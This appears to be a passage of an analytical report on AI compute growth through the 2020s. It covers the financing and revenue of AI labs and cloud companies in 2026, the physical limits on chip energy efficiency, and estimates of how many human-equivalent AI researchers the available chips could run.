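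In a simple calculation, adding one year to the wait for each tenfold increase in spending delays reaching $1 trillion by about four years, close to Epoch AI's figure. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 5.3 steps of 2.2-fold growth. Each step is about a third of an order of magnitude, so it takes about four months longer than the one before. If the first step takes a year, the steps take a little over nine years instead of 5.3. Counted from mid-2025, they end in late 2034. If a tenfold increase added only four months to the wait, which Epoch AI considered plausible, the date would be around 2032.

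Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument. Investors might not need to wait for sales figures if tests became good enough to predict what a model will earn. Builders can also move faster than usual. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money. Governments, robots, or AI systems that plan construction could speed up building further.

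A stronger objection is that the labs have not slowed down since 2025. OpenAI roughly tripled its compute budget for 2026, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Both labs have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of future capacity without waiting to see what the previous increase in spending earned. So far, companies have dealt with the delays Epoch AI described by committing money earlier.

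That makes mistakes more expensive. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to a very wide range of outcomes one or two years later, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported. A company that grows 10% a month is almost ten times larger after two years, while one that grows 7% a month is only five times larger. If a company buys chips for the first outcome and gets the second, it will have no paying customers for half of them. An AI company might use the spare chips for research, but it would still have to pay for them. If it buys too few chips, it has to turn customers away, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026 when it ran short of servers, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

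### Who will pay

The big cloud companies used to pay for data centers with cash from their other businesses. In June, Epoch AI calculated that this cash was growing by 23% a year and their capital spending by 70%, and that spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. The estimate was close. By October, the cash that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had left after capital spending had fallen 70% in a year, to a 12-month total of $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in. Epoch AI's trend lines had Alphabet not reaching that point until early 2027 and Meta until later that year, although a European fine and a large inventory purchase made Alphabet's quarter look worse.

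If these companies had to limit their spending growth to 23%, compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year (1.23 × 1.49). Growing faster requires outside money, which they have started to raise. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares, according to The Decoder. The five companies also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The Italian report also cites Bank of America's forecast that capital spending in 2027 will be $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than the cash available.

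The gap would widen quickly after that. If cash grew by 23% in 2028 and spending by 70%, the companies would be short by about $750 billion that year. If spending grew by 41% instead, enough for compute to grow 2.1-fold, they would be short by about $410 billion. For comparison, Anthropic's share offering in November, the largest in history, raised $81 billion.

These companies are still very profitable, and most of them can borrow much more. But the rating agency Moody's warned in July that their plans could "threaten credit quality", and estimated that they, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave already owed about $460 billion directly. Oracle has the least room to borrow more. S&P Global, another rating agency, downgraded it to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

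Labs without a large older business have to rely on outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how Anthropic raised it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. For the chips, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the machines sold. Broadcom, which profits when TPUs sell, guarantees most of the debt.

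The interest rates give a rough idea of how risky investors think the debt is. Investors accepted 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't guarantee and that is repaid last. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion for five data centers, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' compute.

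That conclusion seems right for deals of this size but may not hold for much larger ones. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028. On similar terms, this could take nearly $700 billion of debt and some $600 billion of guarantees. A guarantee also loses value just when lenders need it, because a slump that stopped a lab from paying its rent would hurt its chip suppliers too. The Information reports the opposite view to Epoch AI's, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It puts the possible cost of the data centers the world might want by 2030 at almost $7 trillion.

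### Revenue and the markets in late 2026

All this lending depends on revenue that doesn't exist yet. If the industry spends $1 trillion a year on equipment that lasts five or six years, it will eventually have to spend about $1 trillion a year just replacing what wears out, and its revenue has to cover that before electricity or staff. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) quotes an estimate that generative AI was earning about $175 billion a year in June. That would have to grow almost sixfold to cover the replacements, though advertising and other older businesses bring in enough to cover the cost of some of the chips.

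Sixfold growth is more plausible than it sounds. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. If revenue across the industry tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in about 19 months. You and Bye also point out that two companies that tripled their revenue every year would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. So either their growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

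OpenAI's growth has slowed, at least for now. Its revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, according to Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas* (2026). But its annualized revenue was around $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* attributes much of the shortfall to a weak reception for GPT-6.2. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that is nearly four times its current annualized revenue each year.

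Two bad months after a very good quarter are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, and OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. Still, investors have become more careful with the company. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*, it is now trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

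Anthropic's accounts better justify the spending. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, while its compute bill rose less than fourfold, to $8.95 billion. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year came mostly from an accounting rule that counts a rise in its own valuation as a cost. Serving customers took at most 27% of the compute bill, and most of the rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The company could therefore cut its spending sharply if it had to, but doing so would reduce the compute available for automated research.

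Anthropic's future bills are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five biggest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. Revenue grew 45% in three months to reach $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or $67 billion at a yearly rate. At that pace, it would pass $103 billion a year within about four months, though thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* calls the third-quarter result disappointing by Anthropic's standards.

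Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from at least $518 billion to $807 billion. The higher figure includes spending that may never happen, while about 80% of the lower figure is due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

Nvidia's results show no sign yet of a slowdown. Its data center revenue in the quarter to late October was $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year, enough to double the computing power it sells even if performance per dollar had not improved. Sales to the biggest cloud companies rose 71%, in line with the trend in their capital spending. Sales to everyone else rose 195%, which is less reassuring because these buyers include smaller cloud companies with weaker finances. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports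 that Nvidia has also promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier, mostly because of long contracts for memory. About $203 billion of that falls in its next financial year, which runs to January 2028. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

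Stock market investors have been much more nervous. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after its October results, despite record profits across the big technology companies. Kyle Rodda, an analyst quoted by The Business Times, blamed the wider fall in share prices in October and November on fears that AI was earning less than investors had hoped and that companies would cut their investment. The news about OpenAI set off another fall in December, when South Korea's main share index, which is dominated by memory makers, lost about 5%. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price soon after the listing, but by early December they were 45% above it. Investors seem worried about which companies will earn enough to pay for their chips, but still willing to invest in the ones they believe in.

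Spending for 2027 looks fairly safe. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have all told investors to expect more spending, and Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Later years are much less certain. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if investors lost confidence this winter, the labs would probably still receive most of their new chips in 2027 and not notice the shortage until 2028.

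## How far are today's chips from the limits of physics?

Money, factories and power plants limit how fast computing power can grow over the next few years, while physics limits how much computing is possible with a given amount of energy. If today's chips were already near that physical limit, further growth would depend almost entirely on finding more electricity.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off some heat whenever it deletes information. Erasing a bit means forcing something that could have been a 0 or a 1 into one known state. The information the computer loses becomes disorder in its surroundings, which is heat. The least possible amount is

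E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvins) this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second, and it could pay for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of adding 2 and 2. The inputs can't be recovered from the answer, 4, because 1 and 3 have the same sum. An operation that replaces two 8-bit numbers with one 8-bit number erases at least 8 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

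Today's chips are far from the limits of physics. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt data center full of its Rubin chips at 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10^12 per joule. Landauer's limit would allow roughly five million times as many operations per joule.

### Where the energy goes

Switches can't work reliably at Landauer's limit, because heat jostles their electrons. In a simple model, the chance that heat flips a switch in a given cycle is e^(-E/kT), where E is the energy holding the switch in place. At Landauer's limit, that chance is one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so even at 40 kT per switch, the chip would make about 600 errors a second. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable logic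 at about 100 kT.

They calculate that the best transistors today use about 100 times that minimum. A chip also needs thousands of switches to multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total. At 40 attojoules (4 × 10^-17 joules) each, 2,500 switches would use 10^-13 joules.

| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's limit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
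| Switching a transistor, practical minimum | 4 × 10^-19 | 140 |
| Switching a transistor today | 4 × 10^-17 | 14,000 |
| One 4-bit operation, Rubin data center | 7 × 10^-14 | 25 million |
| One 16-bit operation, Rubin data center | 6 × 10^-13 | 220 million |
| Reading one 16-bit number from high-bandwidth memory | 9 × 10^-11 | 30 billion |

The last row comes from *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026), which gives figures for older 7nm chips. On these chips, fetching a 16-bit number from high-bandwidth memory takes about 270 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication and addition.

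Moving data takes a lot of energy because a chip sends a signal by charging a wire, and longer wires take more charge. The wires inside a multiplier are far shorter than those leading to memory. Shrinking transistors hasn't solved this, since the charge needed for each centimeter of wire has hardly changed in two decades. Designers therefore try to have the chip use each number many times after fetching it. At its rated speeds, Rubin can do about 400 operations on 16-bit numbers for each one it reads from memory.

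### The limit for today's kind of chip

Nearly all processors use a type of circuit called CMOS, which discards the energy stored in its transistors and wires each time they switch. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. They divided the energy of one operation into two parts:

E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (C × L × N × V²)

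The second part is the energy needed to charge the wires. C is the capacitance per meter of wire (how much charge each meter holds per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage.

For each quantity, they chose a range for the best chip anyone might build. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so their range for the number of switches starts at 30. It goes up to 3,000 because real chips also need control circuits. They assumed the average wire could shrink to between 12.5 and 190 nanometers, and the voltage could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the resulting efficiencies.

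The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. The number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues divided by 16 to compare this with 16-bit chips. That gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. At the middle values of their ranges, the switches and the wires each account for about 5 × 10^-17 joules.

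The estimate is very uncertain. Its standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so the room for improvement over the H100 could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The estimate may also be too high for AI, because its wire lengths cover only the arithmetic unit and omit the long distances data travels to and from memory.

Rubin does about 1.6 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, counting the power of the whole data center. The physical limit is about 180 times higher. At the rate of improvement reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), chips would reach it in about 15 years.

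Recent progress on 16-bit arithmetic has been slower than that. If the H100's power includes its share of the server's power, Rubin is only about twice as efficient as the H100 after four years, a gain of 20% a year. On 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin is 4.5 times as efficient, a gain of 46% a year, because Nvidia has designed its newer chips to favor low-precision work. The table shows when chips would reach the limit at different rates of improvement, starting from Rubin at the end of 2026.

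| Efficiency gain per year | 37-fold room left | 180-fold room left | 920-fold room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2037 | 2042 | 2047 |
| 26% | 2042 | 2049 | 2056 |
| 20% | 2046 | 2055 | 2064 |

Progress would probably slow before chips reached the limit, as the remaining improvements became harder to find. Past forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) extrapolated from a doubling of energy efficiency every 1.57 years, the average from 1946 to 2009, and projected that chips would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. But the doubling time had already lengthened to about 2.7 years after 2000, according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite.

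### What the brain gets from 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which makes it a natural comparison for the efficiency of chips. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a brain can do. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

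Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. Other methods gave different answers. For example, scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina suggested 10^16 to 10^20, though he put little weight on this estimate.

| FLOP/s needed to match the brain | Operations per joule at 20 watts | Power for the same rate on Rubin (16-bit) |
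|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 6 watts |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 600 watts |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 60 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | 5 × 10^19 | 600 megawatts |

Using Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's computing power, the brain is about 30 times as efficient as Rubin on 16-bit arithmetic and less than four times as efficient on 4-bit arithmetic. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, Rubin is more efficient than the brain. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gives the brain a bigger lead, between 1.5 and 3.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 30 to 3,000 times), because he starts from a higher estimate of the brain's computing power and assumes that chips in real use fall well short of their rated efficiency.

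The brain shows that 20 watts is enough for human intelligence, but not how far chips can improve. It doesn't do decimal arithmetic, and a 20-watt computer at Landauer's limit could do about 10^21 8-bit operations a second, far more than Carlsmith thinks the brain's work requires. Even with a perfectly efficient chip, a lab would still have to train a model that used it well.

### Getting past the CMOS limit

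Lower precision is the most mature way to save energy. Nvidia introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100 generation and 4-bit with Blackwell. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so Nvidia's format adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor for each block of 16 numbers, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. Neural networks tolerate low precision surprisingly well, losing a little accuracy in some tests. But Ho and colleagues already assumed 4-bit arithmetic, and few bits are left to remove. Lemieux and Overton also note that multiplication now uses less energy than addition.

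Optical links send data as light, which avoids charging a long wire. Most of their energy goes into converting between electricity and light at each end, so they save the most energy over long distances. Data centers already use optical fiber between racks and buildings, and chip companies are moving the conversion closer to the processor. Optical links within a chip are less mature, and computers that calculate with light are still mostly experimental. If wires account for half of a system's energy use, the upper end of Mamaluy and colleagues' estimate, even links that used no energy would only double the system's efficiency.

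Mamaluy and colleagues favor analog circuits, which replace the thousands of switches in a multiplication with a few transfers of electric charge. They hope these circuits will use 1 to 100 femtojoules (10^-15 to 10^-13 joules) per operation. Rubin is already rated at about 70 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, so analog chips would have to reach the lower part of that range to offer a worthwhile improvement. They would also need new kinds of transistors, which so far exist mainly in simulations.

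Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could run a calculation forward, save the answer, then run it backward to clear its memory without erasing anything. This takes twice as long, though he later found a faster version that uses more memory. The circuits must also raise and lower their voltages gradually, so they can recover the energy instead of turning it into heat.

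Reversible circuits must run slowly to save energy. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing them, estimates that halving their speed roughly halves the energy of each operation. A lab would then need twice as many chips to do the same work in the same time, which would not be worthwhile today. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Halving the electricity would save $1,500, but the second chip would cost another $30,000. Reversible chips would make more sense if chips became very cheap or a fixed power supply left no alternative.

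Reversible computing is at an early stage. In an August 2025 test, a chip from the London company Vaire Computing used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip for the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That makes it about 1.4 times as efficient, a gain equal to about a year of ordinary progress. eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit* reports that the company's first design contained only simple logic, such as adders, and was made with an old 22nm process. Vaire believes that all computing will be reversible in 15 years, but it has an obvious interest in thinking so. Outside experts told Science News that the chip was a real advance but still needed much more development.

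### How much energy the Earth could supply

Using more energy can also increase total computing power. The world's electricity use in 2025 averaged about 3,300 gigawatts, and by the end of that year AI data centers had the capacity to draw roughly 1% of it. If AI could use 30% of the world's electricity, the top of Forethought's range, it would have about 980 gigawatts, 33 times its capacity at the end of 2025. At Rubin's efficiency, that would power about 3.5 billion H100e.

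AI could use up that share soon. At the growth rates that would bring its power demand to 260 gigawatts by the end of 2030, AI would need 980 gigawatts by late 2033. Grid connections and equipment would probably slow that growth first. Even so, the world would have to build many more power plants years before chips reached the CMOS limit.

Forethought thinks solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together with a hundredfold increase in AI's share of electricity, this would allow AI's power supply to grow by about five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would add another nine. But AI has already used part of the hundredfold increase, since Forethought assumed that it took only 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. The solar figure is also extreme, because the world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts of energy in total, and 3,000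 times as much would be a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

A less extreme calculation still leaves plenty of room for growth. If solar panels covered 1% of the world's land and produced an average of 45 watts per square meter, they would generate about 20 times as much electricity as the world used in 2025. Building them would take a long time, but their output would be well within physical limits.

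### When physics would matter

Physical limits are unlikely to determine whether AI can do AI research by 2030. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips will be about four times as efficient as Rubin by the end of 2030, and by the central estimate they could still improve another 45-fold. Even under the pessimistic estimate, which allows a 37-fold gain over Rubin, chips improving at that rate wouldn't reach the limit until 2037. Delays within a single training run could separately limit its size, but that limit is also far above any planned run.

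The physical limits of ordinary chips rule out some of the most demanding routes to automated research. At the CMOS limit, a dollar of electricity, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, would power about 10^22 16-bit operations. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, would need only about $20 million of electricity. Repeating all the computation of evolution, the 10^41 FLOP at the top of Cotra's range, would need electricity costing some 80,000 times the world's yearly economic output.

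Physical limits could also matter sooner if AI made chip design much faster. A 180-fold gain in efficiency is about seven and a half doublings, which would take 15 years at the current pace but less than four if efficiency doubled every six months. Chip factories would still have to produce each improved design before a lab could use it.

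## How many human-equivalent researchers could the chips run?

A lab that had trained a model able to do AI research could put it to work the same day, on chips it already had. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the hardware behind such a model could run "millions of instances" of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Estimates of how many human researchers this would equal differ enormously, partly because chips produce far more text in some kinds of work than in others and nobody knows how much text from a model equals a day of human work.

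### Reading and writing

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes all the tokens of the input, such as a question and its accompanying files, at once. It then generates its answer one token at a time. During the first stage, the model stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole input again for each new token.

The chip's calculating speed limits how fast a model can read, because thousands of tokens share a single pass through the model's parameters and keep the processors busy. To write each new token, the chip has to move the parameters and stored results from memory to the processors, which then do only a little arithmetic with them. Memory bandwidth therefore limits writing speed, and the processors are mostly idle.

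Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so moving all the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. With few requests, this would take up nearly all the rack's time. But one pass through the parameters can produce a token for every request in a batch, so with a large batch, moving the parameters takes less time per token.

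Suppose each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request, 1 for reading and 0.5 for writing. Moving the parameters a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds for the whole batch, and moving the stored results adds 0.5 milliseconds per request. The rack can calculate for one batch while it moves data for another, so the time for a batch of B requests is whichever of the two is longer:

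time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 300 | 294,000 | 980 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 3,000 | 667,000 | 220 |

Increasing the batch from 100 requests to 870 raises the rack's output sixfold and slows each request by less than a third. Beyond that, the processors are fully busy, so a larger batch slows each request without raising output.

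Real racks do worse than this. When Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs, the best fit assumed that the chips reach about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. Operators recover some of the lost speed by using a small "draft" model that predicts several tokens ahead, which the large model can then check in one pass. With these adjustments, a GB200 rack running Kimi produces about 400,000 tokens a second.

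### Why long inputs cost so much

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that together they could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000, and 500 million with 128,000.

Making the input 16 times as long cuts the chips' output by a factor of 40. The chips have to read more tokens for each one they write, and they also have to compare each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

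AI agents need long inputs because each request includes the agent's instructions, the files it has opened and a record of what it has tried. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a chip can support by replaying recorded coding sessions. NVIDIA reports that the requests in these sessions average about 27,000 tokens and go up to 131,000. If an agent worked on a research project for days, its requests would probably be near the top of that range.

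Even so, 500 million tokens a second is probably too low an estimate for well-run agents. Epoch AI's calculation treats every request as new, whereas agents mostly reread text that the chips have already processed. This rereading accounts for more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Chips can skip most of that work if they have kept the earlier results. But those results take up scarce high-bandwidth memory, and SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations force operators to move some of the results to ordinary memory or disks.

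### From tokens to people

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, starting with the number of tokens the company's models produced. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for serving models, enough for around 10^25 FLOP a day at about an eighth of their rated speed. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so those chips could produce 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures suggested a total near the low end of that range. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion with a quarter added for OpenAI's other customers. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

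One way to convert tokens into a number of workers is to use the speed of human thought. People think at around 380 words a minute, which is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives about 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth more or less than a token of human thought, depending on the task. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would.

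Counting the tokens that AI uses on real tasks avoids this problem. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the task-based and thought-based conversions into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million.

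An older method ignores tokens and divides the available computing power by the brain's. 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which equals 116,000 brains if each does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's article says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures imply a 60-fold difference. A fair comparison would also adjust for hours, because the chips run 24 hours a day and a worker works eight. The 116,000 brain-equivalents would then do the work of about 350,000 people, which reduces the difference to 20-fold.

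| Conversion | One worker's day | Workers on OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens used on tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain-equivalent computing power | 10^15 FLOP/s for eight hours | 350,000 |

The brain-based figure is the least useful of these. Carlsmith's range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so the same chips could equal anywhere from 3,500 to 35 million workers. The figure also doesn't account for how well today's models use their computing power. The task-based figure at least measures work that AI has done, though only on tasks AI could finish.

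Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses the price of completing tasks with AI to estimate how much human work chips could do. In METR's study, about $80 of AI use replaced around 13 hours of human work, or about $6 an hour. Milkweed took this to be the price of half an hour on an H100. At that rate, the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2024 could do 8 million hours of human work every hour, less than 1% of what the world's billion or so knowledge workers do in an hour at work.

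The answer depends heavily on the price of a chip-hour, which Milkweed put at about $12. Dividing OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill by the size of its fleet gives a price closer to $2 per H100e. At $2, the same $6 would buy three hours on an H100 instead of half an hour, and the estimate would fall from 8 million to 1.3 million. But some of that $6 was the AI companies' profit, so the true number is probably higher than 1.3 million.

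Milkweed also quotes more relevant figures for automated researchers, from a set of AI research engineering tasks called RE-Bench. In each eight-hour run, the agents wrote about 499,000 tokens and read about 29 million. A run cost $123, compared with $1,855 for a human expert. The agents' output is a little below Epoch AI's range for a day's work, but they read 58 tokens for each one they wrote, so much of the cost would depend on how well the system reused stored results. An agent also may not achieve as much in eight hours as a person does.

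### The world's chips as a workforce

The task-based conversion can also be applied to the world's Blackwell chips. Kimi K2.6 scores about the same as GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it can reasonably be assumed to need a similar number of tokens per task. This report calculated the rough totals in the table by combining Epoch AI's two sets of figures, and Epoch AI has not published these totals.

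| Input per request | Tokens written per second | Workers, if a day takes 8 million tokens | Workers, if a day takes 0.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 220 million | 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 million | 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5.4 million | 54 million |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 400. Uncertainty about tokens per task accounts for a factor of 10, and the length of the input accounts for the remaining factor of 40. The middle row is closest to today's coding agents. A long research project would fall between the middle and bottom rows, depending on how much of its input the chips could skip processing.

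A single lab would have far fewer workers. If OpenAI had used 6% of its 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 to run such agents, its share of the table's totals would have been 70,000 to 700,000 workers with the longest inputs and 0.8 to 8 million with medium ones. Even the lowest figure is about seven times the combined staff of the frontier labs, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000, including people who are not researchers.

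In a later estimate, Epoch AI's Jason Li counted agents instead of tokens. Li used forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments to work out how many chips companies could build from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). The result was 30 to 170 million agents using the best models, or almost 2 billion using a cheap one, DeepSeek V4 Pro (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

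An agent that runs nonstop is active 168 hours a week, the same total as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Li's 30 to 170 million agents would therefore run for as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees work. This conversion counts an hour of an agent's time as an hour of human work, however much useful work the agent does. Li's agent count is best read as an estimate of how many sessions could be open at once.

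### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

The same chips can run many copies of a model slowly or a few copies fast. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* illustrates this trade-off using a model of 10 trillion parameters and a hypothetical chip that the leading company designs for itself. Each chip counts as 100 H100e and has 17.8 terabytes of memory, which it can read at 720 terabytes a second.

To run as many copies as possible, the company puts one instance of the model on each chip. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 5 terabytes, which leaves about 11 for stored results after some overhead, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. The chip has to read all 16 terabytes every time the copies write a token, and it can do this 45 times a second. A thousand chips would therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

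To make the copies fast, the company spreads each instance over ten chips and has it run only ten copies. The ten chips can read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each token now requires reading only 5.3 terabytes, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. But a thousand chips would run just 1,000 copies.

The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. As in Epoch AI's example, small batches are wasteful because the chips have to read all the parameters however few copies share them. Communication between chips also limits how far the company can trade copies for speed, because the time spent moving data would badly slow a single copy spread over all thousand chips.

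Dean's forecast assumes a compromise, with the company running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in the first quarter of 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the last quarter, using 6% of its computing power throughout. Over the year, the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion as the company finds ways to get the same ability from a smaller model. By Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought, 230 tokens a second is 27 times as fast as a person. The forecast's summary gives rounder and more optimistic figures of a million copies at 50 times human speed.

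Compared with running as many copies as possible, the early compromise makes each copy five times as fast and reduces total output by only 13%. If each instance spans four chips and runs 300 copies, Dean's formula gives 230 tokens a second per copy. The company's 4,000 chips then produce 69 million tokens a second instead of 79 million.

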